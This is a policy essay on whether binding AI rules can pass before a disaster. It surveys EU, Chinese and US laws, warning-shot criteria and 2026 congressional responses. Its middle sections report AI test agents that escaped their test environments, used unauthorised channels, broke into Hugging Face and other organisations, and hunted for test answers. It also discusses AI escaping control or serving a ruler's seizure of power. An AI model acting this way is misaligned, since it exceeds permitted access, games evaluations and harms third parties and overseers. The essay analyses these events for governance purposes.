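In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. From 1 January 2027 the amended act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

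Illinois has a broadly similar law, SB 315. California's two 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are about who checks AI systems. Legislators introduced both in February 2025, well before the July incidents. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify a developer's safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither proposal would have stopped a company from building or selling a model.

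Opponents of state regulation have tried to override these laws at the federal level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override all of these laws with one statute. The EU's deadlines are also binding, but legislators were able to move them by an ordinary vote.

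### China's rules for public services

China regulated AI-generated content earlier than most countries. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers faked video and voices, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. They require providers to label such content and verify users' identities.

Chinese regulators published a draft of the Interim Measures for generative AI in April 2023 and the final text in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. The service must reflect "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Regulators can suspend a service and impose penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026.

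The measures are stricter than any of the American laws in one respect, because companies needed official approval before they could offer chatbots to the public. The Chinese search company Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot to everyone only at the end of August 2023. The measures took a valuable option away from powerful firms without a prior disaster, but they did so to protect the government's control over what people read. They do not cover systems that a firm or research institute builds without offering them to the public, and they give the state more power over AI without limiting the state's own use of it.

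### How the rules passed without a disaster

ChatGPT drew much of the attention to AI that a disaster might have drawn. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation, and the December compromise kept binding duties but applied the heaviest only to the most capable models. China published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Like hydrogen bomb tests, ChatGPT demonstrated what a technology could do, but millions of people could try it, and it frightened people far less.

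The Commission had written most of the EU's Act before ChatGPT arrived, so attention alone does not explain the Act. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream held a proposal by then. European law already required makers of lifts, toys and medical devices to check their products against safety standards before selling them, and the Commission extended this approach to AI. The duties depend on standards that somebody has to write, which is a weakness of this approach. Those standards were late, which gave legislators the reason for the 2026 delay.

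Smaller harms also helped get binding rules adopted. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring system had treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. The Act's rules on public benefits therefore address a harm that had already occurred. By contrast, when Newsom signed SB 53, no AI system had caused anything like 50 deaths in a single incident.

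Some regulated companies supported the rules. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. The leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law required little new from them and bound competitors that might otherwise have neglected safety. Such support suggests that a rule restricts companies little, but does not prove it. The US chemical industry accepted international limits on CFCs in 1986, and by 1996 governments had tightened those limits so much that richer countries made almost no CFCs.

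### Exemptions for military and security use

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, reports that negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of the talks. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, according to a Commission proposal published by EU Monitor, so the EU had limited room to do otherwise.

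The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so the Act should apply to a system that police use against both ordinary crime and terrorism. However, Verfassungsblog warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A government that wanted to avoid the Act could buy a separate system for its intelligence service.

The states that wrote the Council of Europe convention chose not to require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside it altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, because the clause grants the exemption on the understanding that governments will still obey human rights law and respect their democratic institutions. But the government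 that claims the exemption also decides whether it applies. SecurityWeek observes that in tense times a state can describe almost anything as national security. South Korea's president did so in December 2024, when he said martial law was needed to protect the country from supporters of North Korea.

American states cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so SB 53 puts duties on companies that supply the Pentagon but not on the Pentagon itself. No law described here stops an army or an intelligence service from using obedient AI as its government wishes. Older laws, including constitutions and the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, may still do so, but their drafters assumed that people would carry out the orders.

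The most important exception is the AI Act's limit on live face recognition. Police may use it to identify people in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or catching people suspected of serious crimes, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The European Parliament had wanted a full ban, while the member states wanted more freedom for their police. Because the rule limits what governments do with AI that works as intended, it is the closest these laws come to limiting the principal. It is weaker than the limits on companies because each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and intelligence services can rely on the national security exemption.

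### Grading the rules

| Rule | Adopted | Who is bound | Heaviest penalty | Had the harm occurred? | Did it remove a valued option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | July 2023 | Companies serving the public in China | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Partly | Yes, for companies: release without state approval |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Developers and users of AI in the EU, outside national security | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Partly | In part: live face recognition by police |
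| Council of Europe convention | May 2024; not in force by late October 2026 | Nobody yet | None | Partly | No |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Developers of the largest models | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No, after amendment |
| EU bans on sexual images | July 2026 | Developers and users of AI in the EU | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes | Very little |

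Compliance is hard to judge so early. The Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's law did not yet apply at the end of that year.

SB 53 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that binding AI rules cannot be adopted before a catastrophe. It binds the companies that build the most capable AI, and California adopted it before the kind of harm it addresses had occurred. But this counterexample is weaker than it seems, because the companies lost almost nothing they wanted. A narrower claim fits the record better, which is that before a catastrophe no government will forbid a leading developer to release a profitable model, or forbid its own security services to use AI as they like. China's measures contradict the part about developers, although they moved power from companies to the state. No rule adopted so far contradicts the part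 about security services, unless police count as one.

Even the narrower claim, that democracies will never prohibit companies from releasing dangerously capable models before a disaster, looks doubtful. Two American state legislatures passed bills containing such a prohibition, and no disaster had prompted either. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, vetoed the first bill, SB 1047. If he had signed it, the claim would have been disproved. The governor of the other state had the prohibition removed from the second bill. Both governors were responding to pressure from the industry, however, and a later governor would face it too.

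These laws are consistent with the weak form of the claim, that binding rules are much less likely before a catastrophe than after one. They cannot confirm it, because nobody has seen what governments would do after an AI catastrophe. They do suggest that the claim applies more strongly to some rules than to others. Governments adopted disclosure and testing requirements within three years of ChatGPT's release, but they have adopted hardly any limits on their own use of AI and have written exemptions for their armies and intelligence services.

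## AI warning shots and the incidents of 2026

Premise 4 of the argument from history is that no AI disaster of the needed kind has happened. That was probably still true in early December 2026. But in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and over the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further break-ins. The damage was slight compared with Chernobyl's, but the incidents attracted enough attention to test whether a warning without a disaster can produce binding rules. They also bear on premise 3, that AI is not relevantly different from earlier dangers. Some people think it differs because it may give no useful warning, and others because it threatens the politicians who would have to act.

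### What a warning shot has to do

In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The event has to be reasonably likely and come early enough for governments to respond. It has to be visceral, so that it makes an impression on people who don't follow the subject. It has to be sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly, and unexpected, because people have no reason to rethink their views after an event they all predicted. People have to believe that AI caused it, and they have to turn against further AI development, which the researchers call backlash, rather than conclude that they need more AI. Finally, somebody has to have a well-formed response ready.

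Backlash matters more for AI than it did for reactors. Chernobyl gave no government a reason to build more reactors like the one that exploded, but an AI disaster could be an argument for more AI if nothing else can defend against the next disaster. The closest parallel is Hiroshima, which persuaded Stalin that he needed a bomb.

If the eight criteria were independent and an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. The actual chance is probably higher, since a very severe event is likely to be visceral and unexpected as well. A binding rule does not require all eight, either. The ozone hole was not visceral, but it helped produce the Montreal Protocol.

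### A pandemic and a blackout

A pandemic that somebody started with help from AI would horrify people and take most of them by surprise, but the main difficulty would be attribution. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and here they would have to show both that a person had made the pathogen and that AI had made a real difference. The pathogen might carry no sign of how its maker designed it. A company that hosts AI models could search its records for the conversations, but that would help only if it had kept them and was willing to admit what they contained. A careful attacker would split the work between several accounts or use a freely available model that no company monitors.

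A backlash against AI would also be doubtful, because AI companies have long promised faster drug discovery and governments would want AI to help find a vaccine. A severe pandemic could even overwhelm governments while AI development continued, using up the time left for a response.

An attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI. Many attackers already use it, and investigators can sometimes recognise it from the speed of the work. Public reaction seems to depend on how much an attack disrupts daily life. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the hackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. That attack was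 technically much harder, but the power came back within hours and few people abroad noticed.

Attacks on infrastructure are less surprising, because they have become more common over many years and films have shown them for even longer. Any anger might also turn into demand for AI that can find and fix security flaws. In 2025, after disrupting hackers who had used Claude for most of an operation, Anthropic argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. If the attacker were a hostile state, people would probably blame the state rather than the AI.

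The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response, and that governments should therefore act now. But they set a high standard for an appropriate response: restraints strong enough to prevent superintelligence from killing everyone. The response to a blackout could fall far short of that and still include a binding law on power station security, just as Chernobyl led to a duty to report accidents but not to the end of nuclear power.

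### A danger that gives no warning

*Will there be warning shots?*, online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI system into helping with a bioweapon, AI companies could claim that a smarter system would have seen through it.

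Another part of the argument is that developers may be unable to learn from a failure. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause because its engineers understood every component. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

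Even a clear warning may not lead to action. Biologists had worried about laboratory leaks before COVID-19, and some experts thought a leak might have caused it, yet in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing in most of the world with few restrictions. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with the American response to the attacks of September 2001. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, though Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might similarly use a small AI disaster to do it. This matches Kingdon's point that proposals wait for a problem, but the Iraq example shows that the proposal may have little to do with the problem.

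The claim that superintelligence gives no warning depends on a system's abilities growing together, so that one able to do enormous harm would also know when to hide. But AI could become very good at breaking into computers while remaining poor at judging whether anyone will notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were like this, breaking into a well-known technology company but leaving thousands of traces.

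The argument also applies only to AI that acts on its own behalf. If an obedient AI carries out a person's plot, that person chooses when to act and can misjudge the timing, as South Korea's president did when he declared martial law in December 2024.

### Whether politicians would fear for themselves

A different objection to premise 3 is that the earlier disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident because it was unlikely to kill them. The first AI disaster could kill everybody, including politicians. Politicians who realised this would treat AI as they treat a possible war. On this view, the obstacle is that too few of them have paid attention, and that can change without anybody dying. Its supporters point out that concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026. They also cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised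 before anyone had set one off.

Governments that recognised the power of nuclear weapons mostly tried to get them. Leaders in Washington and Moscow were personally in danger from about 1950, but they built tens of thousands of warheads before agreeing to limit them. Leaders who fear for their own lives may join an arms race or sign a treaty, depending on whether they think their rivals will stop too.

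Leaders also have to believe in the danger. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that in September 2026 President Trump still called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax". He had access to better information than almost anybody, and his own life was at stake.

With obedient AI, the leader who commands the system has less to fear from it than anyone else does. It might protect him from a coup, an uprising or a lost election. His opponents have a strong personal reason to want limits, but while he is in office they usually lack the votes to override him.

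### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agent ran on OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent got in through flaws in how Hugging Face processes data, gave itself wider access and moved through internal systems. The agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

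The models were taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI says it had reduced their safeguards for the test, and that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared computers, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report on the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out, somewhat cautiously, what it could do.

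According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that, before the incident, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. NASA had treated foam strikes in much the same way before the loss of Columbia. OpenAI's agents had also entered the systems of organisations other than Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

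None of this came close to the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on infrastructure | Hugging Face |
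|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Yes | It happened |
| Early enough | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | No |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | To the public, mostly |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Backlash against AI | Unlikely | Doubtful | Some |
| Response ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation | Partly |

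In the table, the July incident looks like a good warning shot, except that the public did not feel its effects. It caused no queues at petrol stations, and most people had no reason to visit the website. Attribution was unusually clear because Hugging Face worked out that the intruder was an AI agent and OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. If OpenAI had kept quiet, investigators might have taken much longer to identify the source. After Chernobyl, by contrast, a Swedish power station detected the radiation without help from the Soviet government.

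The incidents also contradict a prediction in *If Anyone Builds It*, which called the response to earlier misbehaviour in laboratories "a collective shrug" and expected that slightly more serious escape attempts would not be news. The incidents stayed in the news for months in 2026, and members of Congress cited them in letters and bills.

### What Congress did

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. A company that defied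 an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Such a mismatch can easily happen when legislators react within two days, presumably with a text they had mostly written already and may have designed for a different problem.

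The broader FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, when a draft existed. But the House numbers its bills in order, and this one has a higher number than the Kill Switch Act, so it was probably introduced after the break-in. As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed to keep stricter state laws, but Obernolte had not yet agreed.

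In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to keep running when a human tries to shut it down, and to enter secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had already done in July.

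All three bills were still pending in early December. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described several new bipartisan efforts in mid-September. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate AI systems. Most of these efforts appeared in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. The timing suggests that these warnings may have moved Congress as much as the break-in did, though each probably made the other more persuasive.

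Solender observes that the two parties now cooperate most often in crises, citing three laws from 2021 and 2022. Two of them mainly provided funding, one for infrastructure and the other for semiconductors and research. Binding rules on a rich industry are harder to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and sent members home until after the election. Republican Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that a general AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably for the rest of the year. He proposed a kill switch that companies would control themselves.

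It is too early to count this as a failure. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the Dodd-Frank Act nearly two years after the worst of the financial crisis. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and an election took place in that time.

### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House, and a Senate split of 56 to 44. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

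The poll question joined two subjects, so a voter who feared a rogue AI and a voter who feared a higher electricity bill would have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which use a lot of energy and water. These were the most concrete new limits on AI to come out of the election, and they concerned where companies build and how that affects the neighbours. They may slow AI development a little, but they don't require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

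The new majority would need some Republican votes to pass a law over Trump's veto, at most 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted for it. Possible partners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and won a House seat, and the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs. The caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

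The outgoing Congress meanwhile passed an energy bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House sent to Trump on 1 December with the votes of 46 Democrats and most Republicans. The act makes it easier to get permits for power projects, and Crowell & Moring note that it was also meant to protect electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centres. Opponents quoted in *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), published by Common Dreams, an outlet sympathetic to them, said it would speed up the building of AI data centres.

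One binding federal AI rule took effect in these weeks, but it restricted foreign developers. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. By then Congress was in uproar over a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule denied a rival something valuable, which is easier for a government than limiting its own companies or itself.

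### What governments agreed with each other

The United States and China had been moving toward talks on AI before the break-in. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks during Trump's visit to China. At a summit in Washington in late September, they added a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel and that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

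The channel resembles the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, but in 1963 each side knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to Reuters sources quoted in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials were contacting one another directly instead.

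In September, during the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The signatories, who included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, cited the attack on Hugging Face. They want mandatory testing with outside review, a requirement that governments report serious incidents to one another, and a UN body similar to the IAEA that could set standards and verify compliance. The UN's scientific panel on AI had described the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. But the call is only a declaration, and The Tribune notes that the United States and China did not sign it. Neither did Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. The White House Accord, which followed on 29 September, is also voluntary.

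Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese version was vaguer. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes a line from Xinhua in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military operations. Nine days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

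The meaning of Bessent's statement depends heavily on the words "major" and "involved". For example, a commander who approved an attack by a thousand drones and then left them to choose their targets would have been involved in launching it. The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

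The G20 was unlikely to do better while the United States chaired it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on 1 September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Two days later, IANS reported in *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) that members had agreed on principles meant to speed up innovation and investment. The agenda for the leaders' summit in Miami, due in December, was deregulation, energy and technological innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Britain takes over the chair next, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to broker a global agreement on AI.

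| Response | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Pending in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, bill by autumn | Pending; sponsors disagree about state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Pending |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September | Voluntary; the US and China did not sign |
| US-China incident channel | September | Voluntary; not working in mid-November |
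| White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary |
| Ballot measures on data centres | November | Passed |
| US rule on renting chips abroad | 16 November | Binding; aimed at Chinese developers |
| Shenzhen understanding | 19 November | Voluntary; neither side has explained how it would work |
| Energy permitting bill | 1 December | Passed; awaiting Trump's signature |

None of the binding measures in the table limits what the leading American developers may build or release, though some developers may have to put their data centres elsewhere. The warning produced bills, a caucus and promises even though no one had died, so the events of 2026 do not clearly support the strong form of the argument from history. They fit the weak form better, because the response did not include a binding rule about the danger that the incidents had revealed.

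### Rules written for disobedient AI

OpenAI describes its models' actions in July as misaligned with their assigned tasks. The test had prompted them to find and exploit weaknesses, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. Legislators responded sensibly. They want companies to let auditors in, report when a system does something it shouldn't, and be able to shut systems down. These measures don't restrain someone whose system does exactly what they want.

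The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a company from using a model internally, so they might help against a small group of executives who had kept a powerful, obedient AI for themselves. But these orders would come from the commerce secretary or, under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary, and both work for the president. Unless a final law gave courts or Congress a say, a president who was misusing AI could have them shut down a company that refused to help him, and nobody would order him to shut down his own system.

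The Shenzhen understanding has a similar gap. It calls for a human to be involved in the decision, but a human is always involved when AI follows orders, so a ruler who ordered drones to fire on a crowd would comply with it.

Some proposals address the people and institutions that direct AI systems. Democrats have said they will investigate how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would make it a crime to deploy AI that destroys civilian populations. Both depend on the new Congress, and an investigation alone would not create binding rules.

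A warning shot about obedient AI may also be slow to come. Armed machines have entered war gradually. Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, and much of the public discussion has been about the soldiers such machines save. Governments that see such a success tend to want the same machines. The first use of armed robots against protesters in a rich democracy would be harder to ignore. The researchers who proposed the eight criteria worry that people would then blame the police and the manufacturer and overlook the AI developers. If the goal is a limit on principals, however, the police and the manufacturer would be the right ones to blame.

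## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Governments can adopt binding AI rules before a catastrophe, but so far they have adopted few that significantly burden a powerful party. Whether to press for more is a separate question. A campaign for early rules uses up money, expertise and political goodwill, and it may produce bad rules. If it fails, the campaigners might have done more good by preparing for the aftermath of a disaster, though that assumes people will still be able to act then.

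### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product, so change is slow and expensive.

CFCs went through both stages. When manufacturers began selling them around 1930, a government could have steered the industry toward other chemicals at little cost, but no chemist knew of a reason to. By 1974 chemists knew of one, but the industry had grown large and had to be persuaded.

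Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider the dilemma especially acute for AI because both the technology and the uncertainty about it are changing fast. Rules adopted too early may not match the risks, while later rules have to restrain people who are less willing to accept them and harder to compel.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example of rules that came too early. Several laws and bills decided which models to cover by characteristics such as the amount of computing used in training. Developers then found that they could make a model much better at reasoning by giving it further training that rewarded good answers. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these reasoning models, although they were plainly among the most capable.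 In a few years, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that covers only the largest companies today may also cover small firms, which may be unable to comply.

Legislators can repair this kind of mistake. California's SB 53 counts the computing used in later rounds of training as well as the first, and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. But its drafters had seen reasoning models, which did not exist when legislators wrote their rules two years earlier. That is a fair argument for waiting a year or two, but not for waiting until a disaster.

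Ball also argues more broadly that nobody can predict what governance advanced AI will need once it is established, partly because AI will change what governments can do. Even so, he doesn't recommend waiting. He proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteer, and protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

The dilemma does not by itself favour waiting, since it describes drawbacks to both acting early and waiting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That seems sensible for safety standards but awkward for limits on rulers, because a rule that is easy to correct is also easy for the ruler to remove.

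Uncertainty about future models is a weaker reason to wait when the concern is obedient AI. It is hard to predict how a future model might escape control, so rules against it may well target the wrong thing. But nobody needs to know how future models will work to foresee that a government might use them to spy on its opponents, since governments have done that with telegrams, telephones and the internet. The other half of the dilemma, the loss of power to make changes, is most severe with obedient AI.

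### Leicht's argument against building too soon

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks much of the work on international AI institutions is wasted. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he distinguishes what he calls a priori governance, meaning treaties and organisations created before powerful AI arrives, from a posteriori governance, which responds to something that has happened. In his view, researchers treat a priori governance as a puzzle that a clever enough design would solve. He doubts a solution exists, because no leading AI power wants anything the others could accept.

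The United States, he argues, needs little from other countries on AI. It would like factories, military bases, intelligence and help with export controls, but not more regulation. Inspections would also expose secrets that both great powers increasingly guard. Smaller countries cannot take the lead instead, because their governments know less about AI than the ones they would want to restrain, and Washington or Beijing might see any proposal of theirs as a plan to catch up.

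His second argument is that governments do not agree on how important AI is. The Biden administration's export rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, put India in the second and split the European Union's members between tiers. Leicht says that if those governments had understood what was at stake, they would have bargained hard over their places, with threats and top-level meetings, but he saw little of this.

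The third concerns speed. Even if negotiators found a treaty that suited everybody today, they would need months or years to finish it, and in that time governments would change their minds about what AI is for. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about product safety. Once AI became famous, the decisions moved from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust compromises that others had made for other purposes, and the Act almost failed.

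Leicht expects a series of narrow agreements instead, each made when incentives suddenly line up. He points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The major naval powers continued an expensive arms race for years after the First World War, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He also admires the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for addressing one risk from one country, though it did not last.

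He wants people to prepare for such moments instead of just waiting for them, by having proposals "in the drawer". These should be short, written in the language of the ministries that would use them, and easy to split up, so that leaders at a summit at two in the morning can take one part and leave the rest. He also wants governments that often mediate, such as those of Switzerland and Qatar, to understand AI before they are needed in a crisis.

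Events since Leicht wrote partly support him. In September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed on a narrow channel for AI incidents. Neither Trump nor Xi was among the 22 leaders who called for control of frontier models that month. But the shared awareness that Leicht found missing grew in 2026 without mass casualties.

The naval treaty also supports his opponents' case. The arms race continued after the worst war in history up to that point, and stopped because of what it would cost to keep going. So even if Leicht is right that governments act only when their incentives change, a catastrophe is just one of the things that can change those incentives.

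The main limit of his argument is that it concerns treaties between rivals, so almost none of it applies to a law that stops a government from using AI against its own citizens. Such a law needs no foreign inspectors, reveals no secrets to China and does not depend on India's position on chips. A government might still claim that the law would help its enemies, but it would have to persuade its own courts and legislature.

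### Some disasters allow no second attempt

People made aviation safe largely by investigating crashes and changing the rules afterwards. That method would fail for an AI system that killed everyone, or for a seizure of power that left nobody able to pass laws.

Emery-Xu and colleagues list four ways in which the world might come to control the military use of advanced AI. In one, a single actor turns a temporary lead into permanent dominance. They consider this "perhaps not unlikely" and think it raises more ethical concerns than almost anything else on their list. They see no reason to assume that whoever first develops transformative AI would be as restrained as the United States, which did not use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to rule the world.

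They also report no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Battleships, which the 1922 treaty limited, had several, including cruisers and submarines. This suggests that early action has a small chance of success. But the finding is no more encouraging for waiting, since a disaster would not supply a substitute for AI, and by then more armies would depend on it.

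### Rules written in a hurry

Leicht, who expects AI agreements to come out of crises, also worries about what they will contain. He cites as a warning the Treaty of Versailles, whose drafters sidelined their experts because the public wanted Germany punished. He thinks the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy and to what followed.

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The government later relied on one section of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, most of them with no connection to terrorism. The public learned of this in 2013 through an unauthorised disclosure, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015, almost fourteen years after the act was signed.

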